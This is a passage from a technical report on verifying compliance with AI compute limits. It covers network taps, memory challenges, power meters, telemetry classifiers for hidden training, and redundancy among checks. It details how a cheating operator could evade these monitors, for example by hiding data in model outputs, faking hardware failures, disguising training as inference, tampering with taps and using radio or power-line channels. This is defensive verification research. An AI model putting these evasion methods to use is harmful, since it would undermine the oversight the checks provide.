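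A one-millisecond limit also does not prevent a remote fetch, which takes about 2 microseconds at most. Amodo therefore requires all connected machines to fill their memory at the same time, so that no spare space remains. Otherwise the verifier would have to disconnect them from one another or measure much shorter delays. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to fill it.

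Amodo estimates from the H200 measurements that filling the memory of one tray in a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Including the tray's 15 terabytes of disk storage would raise this to about 24 hours, because the test disk's write speed averaged only 160 megabytes per second, despite an advertised 4,000. A daily 43-minute fill would take up about 3% of the machine's time. Amodo expects to leave less than a gigabyte for the operating system and drivers, which is enough to hide a small model but not a leading one.

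The same method can check that expected data is in memory. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps able to send data into a cluster could confirm that most of its memory holds the declared model's weights at a given moment.

### What must be true

A verifier can conclude from taps and memory challenges that no significant covert compute took place only if:

- it knows every link and has tapped each one it relies on;
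- the taps are intact;
- declared work explains the traffic;
- no unmonitored physical channel carries useful data.

### Missing links and altered taps

AI data centres have no standard network layout. Some keep the storage network separate from the north-south links, and others run both through the same switches. If the operator has a cable that the verifier does not know about, it can send covert results out through that cable while the taps record nothing unusual. Cankaya recommends monitoring the edge of the building, where only a few fibres leave, and placing several taps along a route to catch unexpected detours.

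An employee could also carry results out on a disk. Scher and Thiergart propose jointly monitored gates for everything that enters or leaves the site, modelled on inspections under the START nuclear treaties. They also propose cameras inside to detect added or modified chips. They expect the gates could be ready in less than two years.

To attack a tap undetected, a prover would have to make it produce plausible false hashes and keep the deception consistent through later audits. If the prover just switched the tap off, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. The usual remedy is to have several simple devices from different suppliers hash the same traffic and to investigate any disagreement. The devices' designers have not yet worked out how one could raise an alarm that a hostile state could not block.

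Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because regulators require evidence of trading. This is encouraging evidence that taps can be fast and reliable, but tampering would be easier in a data centre, because the operator would have the taps in its own building, whereas traders cannot get to the exchange's equipment.

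The design by Cankaya and colleagues has not reached that stage. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the speed of one 100-gigabit link, although other researchers have scrubbed headers at full speed on a reprogrammed switch. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two practical projects under way in mid-2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with replay on a rack of H200s. Lucid has a testbed where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes negative results too.

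### Traffic that declared work does not explain

Many packets on a north-south link are unrelated to inference, such as those from administrator logins, file loading, and monitoring of temperatures and fan speeds. Cankaya lists the mix of this traffic as an open question. The more of this traffic a replay cannot reproduce, the more room the operator has to hide results. One remedy is to limit how much unverifiable data may leave over the link.

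Encryption can make the taps' record unusable. The operator can normally give the replay clusters the old keys, but if a cloud customer protects its privacy by keeping the keys only inside a trusted execution environment, even the operator cannot decrypt the data.

The model's own answers are the largest hiding place. Using the limit that Rinberg and colleagues calculated for replay with some tolerance, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, the data centre in the running example could send out

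*10,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 2 million bits per second*

which would carry a terabyte of stolen or secretly trained weights in about 46 days. With 200,000 GPUs, it would take less than three. This is a worst case, and chips so busy with declared answers would have little time for covert work. Exact replay would remove most of this channel. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes the same quantity the basis of a whole scheme, in which the prover shows that permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts its outputs. The better the prediction, the less room remains for covert results.

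The operator could send much less data by faking hardware failures. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs might have 96 genuine failures a day. If the operator faked failures at that rate and chose the token at which each answer broke off, it could send about 13 bits per failure, or about 1.2 kilobits a day.

The design does not limit incoming hidden messages, since customers' prompts can contain almost anything. An operator could start a covert job with instructions disguised as an ordinary request.

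### Radio, power lines and other channels

A server can also communicate without a data cable. Software can vary a machine's activity to encode data in the machine's radio emissions, sound, heat or power-line current, and a receiver outside the monitored area can decode it. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most serious of these channels because they can carry the most data.

The verifier does not need to silence them completely. Shannon's formula gives the most data that a noisy channel can carry:

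*C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)*

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* the width of the frequency range in hertz, and *S/N* the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A channel one megahertz wide can carry about 6.7 megabits per second if the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, but only about 1.4 kilobits per second if the signal is a thousandth as strong as the noise. Metal enclosures and power-line filters weaken the signal, while jammers add noise. The verifier can also install sensors that send it only an alarm when they detect suspicious emissions.

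Military standards for such shielding already exist, but manufacturers make the best power filters in small numbers and mostly assemble and test them by hand. Cankaya wants cheaper versions that factories could mass-produce. He thinks keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

At one kilobit per second, sending a terabyte of weights out of the building would take about 250 years, so stealing or secretly exporting a large model would be impractical. But the same channel could carry almost 11 megabytes a day, or several long books of text, so the speed limit would do little to stop a covert research project whose valuable result is a few pages long. To detect that project, the verifier would need evidence of the computing itself.

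## Power meters and other physical sensors

Covert computing uses electricity even if its results never leave the building. A meter on the supply line lets the verifier record that use without relying on the prover's chips or software. Undeclared work should raise the reading above what the declared work requires.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much covert compute such a meter could miss. They assumed that the meter and the declaration can both be trusted, and that the meter is perfectly accurate. Even so, they found that power readings alone limit covert compute only weakly.

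### From watts to operations

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

*P = r × F + P₀*

Here *P* is the power in watts, *F* is the number of operations per second and *r* is the energy per operation. *P₀* is the overhead, such as cooling and the current that leaks through a chip even when it is idle.

If the energy per operation, *r*, and the overhead power, *P₀*, never changed, the verifier could calculate the chip's operations per second by subtracting *P₀* from the meter reading and dividing the rest by *r*. Suppose the meter reads 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The chip is performing 220 trillion operations per second if each takes one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), but only 110 trillion if each takes two.

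The prover has a lot of control over *r*, because a chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch:

*r = α × (C/N) × V²*

In this formula, *α* is the share of the circuitry that switches in a clock cycle, *C* is the circuitry's capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), *N* is the number of operations per cycle and *V* is the supply voltage. To find out how much *r* can change, Kimpson and colleagues ran fixed-size matrix multiplications on an A100 and varied everything else they could.

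| What the prover can change | Why it affects the energy per operation | Most expensive case compared with the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | Longer numbers use more circuitry, and the chip completes fewer of them per cycle | 13.5 times |
| Values in the data | Zeros make few circuits switch, while alternating bit patterns make many switch | 1.88 times |
| Where the chip keeps the data | Fetching data from more distant memory takes extra energy | 1.04 times |
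| Clock speed | A faster clock needs a higher voltage | About 1.5 times, an estimate from the physics of chips |

Clock speed does not appear in the formula, because a chip that runs twice as fast also completes twice as many operations. It matters only through the voltage. A prover can make all these changes without touching the meter.

### The largest load a meter can miss

The verifier does not know exactly how much energy the declared work used, so it can raise an alarm only when the total exceeds the most that an honest run could have used. A cheating prover can therefore run the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the rest, up to that threshold, for covert work.

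For example, suppose the prover declares 100 trillion operations in a 16-bit format. On an A100, these use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, so an honest run uses between 110 and 219 joules, plus overhead. If the prover does the declared work with 110 joules, it can use another 109 joules and stay within that range. Covert 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 109 joules is enough for about 214 trillion of them, more than twice the declared number of operations.

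Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of covert compute that the meter cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period in the declared number format. As before, *h* is the share of that capacity that the declared work uses. The energy reading then limits covert work to *s* × *h* + *b*, where

*s = (highest declared cost − lowest declared cost) / lowest covert cost*

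*b = range of the overhead power / (lowest covert cost × capacity per second)*

All energy figures are per operation. The term *s* × *h* is the energy the prover can save on the declared work, and *b* is the energy it can save by keeping the overhead low.

The limit from free machine time, (1 − *h*) × γ, still applies, with γ again the speed advantage of the covert format. The covert work has to satisfy both limits, so

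*β(h) = min[s h + b, (1 − h) γ]*

The energy limit rises with *h*, because more declared work provides more cover. The time limit falls, because less of the machine is free. The prover chooses *h*, so a cautious verifier assumes the worst value, which is where the two limits are equal:

*maximum β = γ(s + b)/(s + γ)*

This holds as long as *b* is smaller than γ.

### The result for an A100

The range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules applies only if another check confirms that the declared work ran in 16-bit format. Without that check, the range would be 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules.

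To measure the energy used by covert work, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same declared job in a series of ten-second windows and added more covert 8-bit work each time. The energy rose by 0.53 picojoules per added operation, and they used 0.51, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. They measured the overhead as 62.9 watts on a cold card and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5% error at each end, the range is 41.2 watts wide.

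The chip's published top speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, so γ is 2. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives

*s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14*

*b = 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26*

*maximum β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16*

The maximum occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, leaving the chip free 58% of the time. Because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, it can do 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations in that free time as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period, so β can exceed one. If the covert work also had to be in 16-bit format, the maximum would be 0.66.

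The formulas also show when the meter is useful:

| Share of capacity used by declared work | Limit from energy | Limit from free time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the prover declares a chip idle, the meter cuts the possible covert work from 2 to 0.26. Once the declared work uses more than 42% of the capacity, the meter adds nothing to what the verifier already knows from the chip's top speed.

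The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit, because it applies only if the prover can combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest-energy covert work and the lowest overhead. In experiments that matched the energy use of cheating and honest runs, Kimpson and colleagues hid covert work equal to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

Not all of that would be useful to a cheating prover. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing, and the covert work in the matched runs used almost as little energy per operation. Running part of a real language model in 8-bit format took at least 2.5 picojoules per operation. Restricting the covert work to realistic jobs like this and adding further checks lowers β considerably.

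### From one chip to a data centre

Under a limit of 10^26 operations a year, a verifier could leave a little over 30% of the 10,000-GPU data centre's capacity unexplained. If the whole site behaved like the A100 in the matched runs, a power meter alone would not be enough to verify compliance with even that loose limit.

Nobody knows whether it would. Kimpson and colleagues took all their measurements on one GPU model, using the chip's own energy counter. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where nobody has a motive to falsify the counter. A meter on the supply line would also pick up cooling and losses in power conversion, which would widen the range of the overhead and so raise β. The researchers also could not set the clock speed. It stayed within about 3% during the main tests, but a prover free to change it would have a wider range of energy use to exploit.

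Baker and colleagues do not offer a version of the formula for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose which machine does which job. They show how that choice could help an operator cheat. Suppose the power reading from one server fits either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, and the reading from another fits either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The operator runs 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but declares 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. The declaration fits both power readings and the operator has genuine results for all the declared work, but 100 units of each job stay hidden. As a remedy, they suggest accepting only declarations that make nearly the most efficient use of the servers as a group.

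The verifier also has to decide where to put the meters. A few standard meters could cover a whole building, but the verifier would have to estimate how much of the electricity went to cooling, network switches and ordinary processors. Meters on the units that distribute power to each server would leave less to estimate. Measuring each AI chip separately would be the most precise, but might require adding thousands of parts and redesigning the servers.

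The verifier could use power meters only to find out when the chips were active, and count chip-hours. It would then compare that count with the chip-hours the declared work should take, which is the number of declared operations divided by the number an efficient operator gets from each chip in an hour. Suppose a declared job needs 10^24 operations and the verifier assumes that chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second average 50% of it. The job should then take about 556,000 chip-hours, and the operator would need to explain any activity beyond that.

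This avoids having to know the energy per operation but depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. An honest operator that reached only 35% would use about 794,000 chip-hours and seem to be hiding 238,000 of them. If the verifier assumed 35% instead, a more skilled operator could reach 50%, finish early and use the 238,000 chip-hours it saved for covert work. According to Baker and colleagues, real efficiency ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

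### Telling training from inference

If a rule forbids training but allows inference, the verifier needs to know what kind of work ran, and the total energy used over a period does not show this. Ansari notes that training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, and that a climate simulation can produce a similar steady load.

Changes in power draw over seconds or fractions of a second are more informative. Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and an update to the weights. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip's arithmetic circuits have less to do and its power draw dips during this step.

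Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded this pattern from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the supply wires of one H200 and took 930 recordings of five seconds each, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, and was right 97% of the time when tested on models whose recordings it had not seen.

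Other researchers use telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using power, network traffic and similar data from a cooperative computing centre. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine NVIDIA GPU models. Their first classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on kinds of undisguised work that were absent from its training data.

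### When the prover disguises training

That first classifier did much worse when Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as something else, and it detected none of the training under some disguises. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and retrained the classifier on them. By the end they had 20 families of disguise, and the final classifier had 98.2% accuracy across the whole collection.

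A real prover might invent a disguise that the verifier has never seen. To simulate this, the researchers left one family at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it.

| Test of the final classifier | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Unseen disguises, average, attacker does not know how the classifier works | 95.2% |
| The same, with attackers who know how it works included | 92.2% |
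| Unseen disguises by attackers who know how it works | 43% to 87% |
| Unseen disguises on several GPUs at once | At least 99.6% |

The results for several GPUs are encouraging because developers train leading models on many chips. But they come from servers with at most eight GPUs, and the attackers who knew how the classifier worked disguised only single-GPU training. The 43% to 87% range may be the most relevant for a verifier facing a rival state, since an intelligence service could try to steal the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari found that attackers with access to an earlier version of the classifier could evade that version up to 94% of the time.

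False alarms are also a problem at this scale. The classifier mislabelled about 3% of the non-training recordings as training. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs running only inference, it might flag about 300 of them at any moment. The verifier could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before raising one, but would then miss more real training.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their outside probe against four ways of disguising training. For each one, they used a classifier that had seen the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed long stretches of inference with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, so the updates took up about 1% of the recording. Detection there ranged from 48% to 88%. They then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update, which raised detection to at least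 98%. Because they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, the higher figure does not show how well the detector would handle a new one.

The tests were also easier than real monitoring in some ways. The inference recordings contained only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers. Every recording of ordinary training included at least one complete update. In a large training run with ten-second steps, many five-second recordings would contain none, so the verifier would have to record for longer.

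Disguises make training slower. Gargiulo and Kulp reported slowdowns for four models, in which the prover lost between 28% and 69% of its normal training speed. At the upper end, a covert run would take more than three times as long, which gives the verifier more chances to detect it and makes the violation less profitable. The LoRA disguise also restricts what the prover can train, so it suits adapting an existing model better than building a new one.

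### Calibration

A meter can be very accurate and still leave the verifier unsure what its readings mean. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a laboratory meter connected to a server with four H100 GPUs. At the settings used there, the meter's error on a supply drawing 1,000 watts would be about 2.3 watts, far less than the 41-watt range that the prover can exploit in the overhead of a single A100. Buying better meters would therefore do little to lower β.

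The sensors inside GPUs are less reliable than external meters. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) cites a test of older hardware in which the built-in sensors' energy readings differed from an external meter's by up to 73%. Newer chips' sensors still miss some power use. According to Kimpson and colleagues, an A100 updates its power reading about every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages only 25 milliseconds of that time. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that researchers often have to artificially lengthen their test programs to get usable readings from built-in sensors.

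Estimating how much power the declared work should draw is harder than measuring how much the machines drew. To make that estimate, the verifier could run the same work on its own similar chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use differed by only 2% to 3% between the A100s they compared, but they did not test how well the figures transfer to other chip models or cooling systems. The weather may also have an effect. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

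The verifier's reference chips may come from a manufacturer that is helping the prover. If those chips drew more power than they needed to, the verifier would set its power limit too high, and the prover could do covert work without exceeding it.

### Tampering

The simplest way to bypass an accurate meter is to use a hidden cable or an unmetered backup generator. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting for both, and comparing the metered electricity with the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the heat from a large unmetered supply would be hard to explain by the metered electricity alone. An unmetered supply for 100 of 10,000 chips might be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

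One proposal is to protect the meters with cameras, regular inspection of a random sample, and housings that show signs of opening. The prover needs protection too, because a device on its power lines could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Both sides could agree on a simple, published design, and the prover could take apart some of the devices to check them. Inspectors could read the records on site while the prover's staff watched, as inspectors already do at nuclear facilities, so the meters would need no outside connection.

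The readings can reveal confidential information even if nobody has tampered with the meter. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical emissions. Their own probe took about ten million readings per second, but their classifier was still about 95% accurate with 1/256 as many. A verifier could therefore record much less detail, though they did not test how much an attacker could learn from the less detailed recordings.

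Telemetry needs a different kind of protection, because the operator controls the software that reads the counters. A prover could replay readings from an hour of permitted inference while it trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware prevents this. In practice, the verifier would need counters that the prover cannot alter, signed readings and proof that the monitoring software is genuine, so this approach relies on the same trust assumptions as attestation. A cloud company checking whether a customer is secretly training a model has an easier task, because it controls the host software and can read the counters itself.

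The outside probe avoids this dependence on the chip but requires access to every machine it monitors. It also cannot replace an energy meter, because it detects only fluctuations in current above about 34 hertz and so misses a steady load. To monitor both the amount and the kind of work, the verifier would have to install both instruments.

### Magnetic fields, sound and heat

Other emissions might fill some of the gaps. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network the GPU was running. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock frequency. The verifier could then look up the voltage for that frequency and remove one source of uncertainty about the energy per operation. They have not tested this, and they leave sound and heat to later work. Ansari describes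 using infrared imaging from a distance to find undeclared data centres, but it would show only that a building is hot.

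## When a second method removes a weak link and when it does not

Each method leaves gaps that another might cover. Whether a second method makes cheating harder depends on how the verifier's conclusion relies on both methods, and on whether one flaw could defeat them both.

### Chains and parallel checks

A chain of assumptions supports its conclusion only if every assumption is true. Attestation relies on six, from the safety of the vendor's keys to the physical security of the machine. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. Adding a seventh assumption of the same quality would lower this to about 70%, because it gives the chain another way to fail.

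In a parallel arrangement, several checks look for the same violation, and the verifier catches it if any one of them raises an alarm, so the weakest check does not limit the overall detection rate. A check that catches only half of all violations still halves the number that get past the others, provided its misses are unrelated to theirs.

Two checks can seem to confirm each other even though one depends on the other. In the TEE.fail attack, the reports came from an Intel chip and another company's GPU. The link between the GPU's report and the machine depended on the Intel report, so forging the Intel report was enough to make both pass.

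Adding a second device can also reduce the verifier's risk while increasing the prover's. Suppose two suppliers each provide a network tap, and each tap independently has a 10% chance of containing a built-in flaw. The verifier is deceived only if both taps are flawed, which has a 1% chance. If either flaw could leak the prover's data, the prover's risk is 19%. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini) studies the design trade-offs that malicious activity and supply-chain risks create for redundant systems.

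### Which methods answer the same question

Two methods can back each other up only if the verifier can use both to answer the same question. The table lists the main assumption the verifier must make when using each method to answer each of its three questions.

| Method | Is the declaration accurate? | Does the declared work obey the rule? | Is the declaration complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The vendor's keys are safe and nobody has tampered with the chip | Inspectors understand what the approved software does | Every chip is on the verifier's list and reports without gaps |
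| Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | The circuit and the checking program are correct | The circuit expresses the rule correctly | Cannot answer |
| Re-execution | The prover cannot predict the sample or influence the replay machine | Tests on the replayed work reveal violations | Cannot answer |
| Network taps | The taps are intact and a replay can explain the traffic | Cannot answer without re-execution | The verifier knows every link |
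| Memory challenges | The answers come from the memory under test | Cannot answer | No unlisted memory is within reach |
| Power meters | Cannot answer | Cannot answer | All electricity passes through the meter and the declared work really ran |
| Sensors that recognise training | The prover cannot disguise training as inference | The same, if the rule bans training | The same, for undeclared training |

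A zero-knowledge proof and a power meter check different things. The proof can show that declared work ran, and the meter can put an upper bound on how much other work ran alongside it. A verifier needs both, and neither can replace the other if it fails. The meter's bound also assumes that the declared work used the electricity attributed to it. If a hollow model passes the proof while using far less computing than its declared size implies, the verifier will attribute too much electricity to the declared work and underestimate how much other work could have run.

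The earlier example of a scheme that catches 99% of false log entries, 95% of rule-breaking entries and 20% of covert jobs shows where to spend the next dollar. A second check on log entries might raise 99% to 99.99%, but the prover would still choose covert jobs and face a 20% chance of detection. A second check on covert jobs that catches half of them would cut the share missed from 80% to 40%, if the two checks' misses are unrelated. The chance of detection would triple to 60%. In general, a prover that picks the easiest route faces a detection chance of

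*p = the smallest value, over all questions, of 1 − (m₁ × m₂ × …)*

where the *m* values are the shares of violations missed by the checks that answer a given question.

Baker and colleagues build this distinction into their design. Each of their six layers is meant to cover every subgoal, so that a complete layer could verify compliance by itself. For instance, the layer built around power meters and similar sensors also includes re-execution of the declared work to test whether it is reproducible. Re-execution and the meters form a chain within that layer, while the six layers are parallel to one another if they are as independent as intended. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and expect that a prover could probably get around the three technical ones until much more research is done.

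### One cause, several failures

Suppose three checks answer the same question and each misses 20% of violations. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same violation with a probability of

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008*

or 0.8%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common cause that defeats all three at once, such as a stolen key that they all rely on. The joint miss rate becomes

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058*

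or about 5.8%, seven times as high. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for AI data centres.

A fourth check of the same quality would lower the total only to 5.2%, and no number of further checks that share the weakness could bring it below 5%. Keeping the original three checks but halving the chance of the common cause would lower the total to 3.3%. Once a verifier has a few good checks on a question, finding the weaknesses they share is more useful than adding another check.

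### Twenty-seven programs

Aircraft and nuclear plants use duplicate hardware because parts tend to wear out at different times. Software engineers applied a similar idea decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, the majority answer should almost never be wrong.

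Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

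Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 127 that would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

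All the common faults found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so training at the same university did not explain the result. Some programmers made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

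### Why separate work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation that does not require the programmers to copy one another. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ* be the share of all possible programs that would fail on a given input. Two programs chosen at random fail independently on that particular input, so both fail with probability *θ*². Over all inputs,

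*probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ*

Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs, which adds to the chance that both fail together. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens. In one example with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, five versions would be enough to push the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes 17 after allowing for differences in difficulty.

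The same reasoning applies to checks on a data centre, even if no common cause defeats them outright. Suppose 80% of violations are easy to detect, so that each check misses 5% of them, and 20% are hard, so that each check misses 80%. The average miss rate is still 20%. For three checks, the joint miss rate is

*0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.10*

or about 10%, instead of 0.8%. Small covert jobs are an obvious candidate for the hard group. They use little electricity, send little data over the network and need few people, so meters, taps and whistleblowers are all more likely to miss them.

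Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding programs to a majority vote can make the vote worse if more than half of all programs would fail on some inputs. A verifier can avoid this by investigating whenever any check raises an alarm, but it will then have more false alarms to deal with.

### What diversity still buys

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students blamed the result on Knight and Leveson's methods. They pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. In their own experiment, some of these faults were in unrelated parts of the programs. The six-language study had not tested for independence.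 Network taps could have the same problem. One might drop packets because its memory is too small and another because its clock drifts, but a single burst of heavy traffic could trigger both faults.

A later study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson report that it also rejected independence. Both experiments nevertheless found that a vote helped on average:

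| Experiment | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA, 20 programs | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

In the 1986 experiment, voting among three programs reduced failures on average by a factor of about 17. If three average programs had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 500. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that results varied widely, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The paper treats diversity partly as insurance against relying on a single, unusually bad version.

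Airbus used separately written flight-control software on its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777, though it did use different types of processor. It reasoned that keeping the software teams apart would limit their communication with system engineers, and that this communication helps catch errors in the requirements. Two rival states that write their own replay programs face a similar choice, because each conversation between their engineers may clear up an ambiguity in the specification or spread a mistake.

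Two checks designed to work differently can catch more violations than two separate attempts at the same check. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model in which programs developed by two different methods tend to fail on different inputs. If violations come in two equally common kinds, and one check misses 35% of the first kind and 5% of the second while the other check does the reverse, each misses 20% on average. Together they miss 1.75%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Aircraft designers seek this effect by using instruments based on different physical principles to estimate speed or altitude. A network tap and a power meter may complement each other in the same way, because a long computation with a short result is hard to detect in network traffic but uses a lot of electricity.

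It is hard to prove that a particular combination achieves this. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft need. AI verification could work with a more modest target, but it would still need many tests. By the same arithmetic as for sampling a log, a red team would have to stage about 300 violations, and see every one detected, to show with 95% confidence that a set of checks misses fewer than 1% of violations. The result would cover only the kinds of attack the red team had thought of.

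Writing many versions of a program has become much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with language models to do this. States could use such models to produce dozens of replay or checking programs from one specification, but programs written by the same model might well contain the same mistakes.

### What the checks on a data centre share

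Several common causes could defeat checks in an AI data centre that seem unrelated on paper.

| Shared element | What can fail together | How to separate the checks |
|---|---|---|
| One chip vendor | Attestation, on-chip counters, replays and power estimates that use the vendor's chips | Replay and calibrate on chips from unrelated vendors |
| One signing key | Every report that the key signs or vouches for | Require signatures from several parties |
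| One team of guards | Seals, taps, meters and gates | Mix the teams and inspect at random |
| One replay program | Every replay cluster that runs it | Write several programs from a shared specification |
| One declaration | Meters, taps and replays that compare their results with it | Estimate the computing needed without the prover's figures |
| One unknown facility | Every instrument at the known sites | Search separately for chips and buildings |

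The chip vendor is probably the hardest of these to avoid, because so few companies make fast AI chips. Replaying a computation on NVIDIA GPUs is not a fully independent check on a report signed by an NVIDIA GPU, because a change that NVIDIA had built into all its chips could affect both.

Extra copies of a security component do not protect against a flaw in a design they all share. Ansari compares two proposals for controlling AI chips from within. One uses a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which he calls a single point of failure. The other spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, so an attacker who disabled one would still have to deal with the rest. But if all 10,000 have the same design, they would all contain any mistake in it.

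Identical copies can sometimes protect against accidental faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite records showing that on Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, two loosely connected machines running the same software survived 82% of software failures, because they were rarely in exactly the same state. A deliberate back door would not depend on such chance differences.

Nearly every other check depends on physical security. Cankaya's design needs controlled access, cameras and possibly guards because it does not rely on seals or signing keys alone to prevent tampering. The guards should come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. A prover that corrupted the whole guard team could tamper with a tap, a meter and a sealed server at once. If the guards for each kind of equipment answered to a different government, the prover would have to corrupt several teams.

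Baker and colleagues' network-tap and sensor layers both need trusted computing clusters to analyse the evidence. If one set of clusters served both, its failure would disable two of the six layers.

The prover's declaration is easier to overlook as a shared weak link because it is not equipment. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-GPU data centre declares jobs that should occupy 60% of the site's capacity, but has found a way to do them with 20%. The outputs are genuine, so a replay reproduces them and the taps find nothing unexplained. The meter shows a plausible total because covert work uses the electricity that the declared jobs saved. All three checks rely on the same inflated estimate, so the covert use of 40% of the site's capacity stays hidden. To detect it, the verifier would have to work out independently how much computing the jobs needed, for example by examining the weights on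 a replay cluster.

### Facilities nobody knows about

An undeclared facility defeats every check in the methods table, and better taps and meters at the known sites would not help. The hidden site could be below the 10,000-chip scale at which satellites can reliably find data centres. With 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of full speed, a prover would reach the strict limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days. With 9,000 such chips, it would reach the looser limit of 10^26 in under 11 months.

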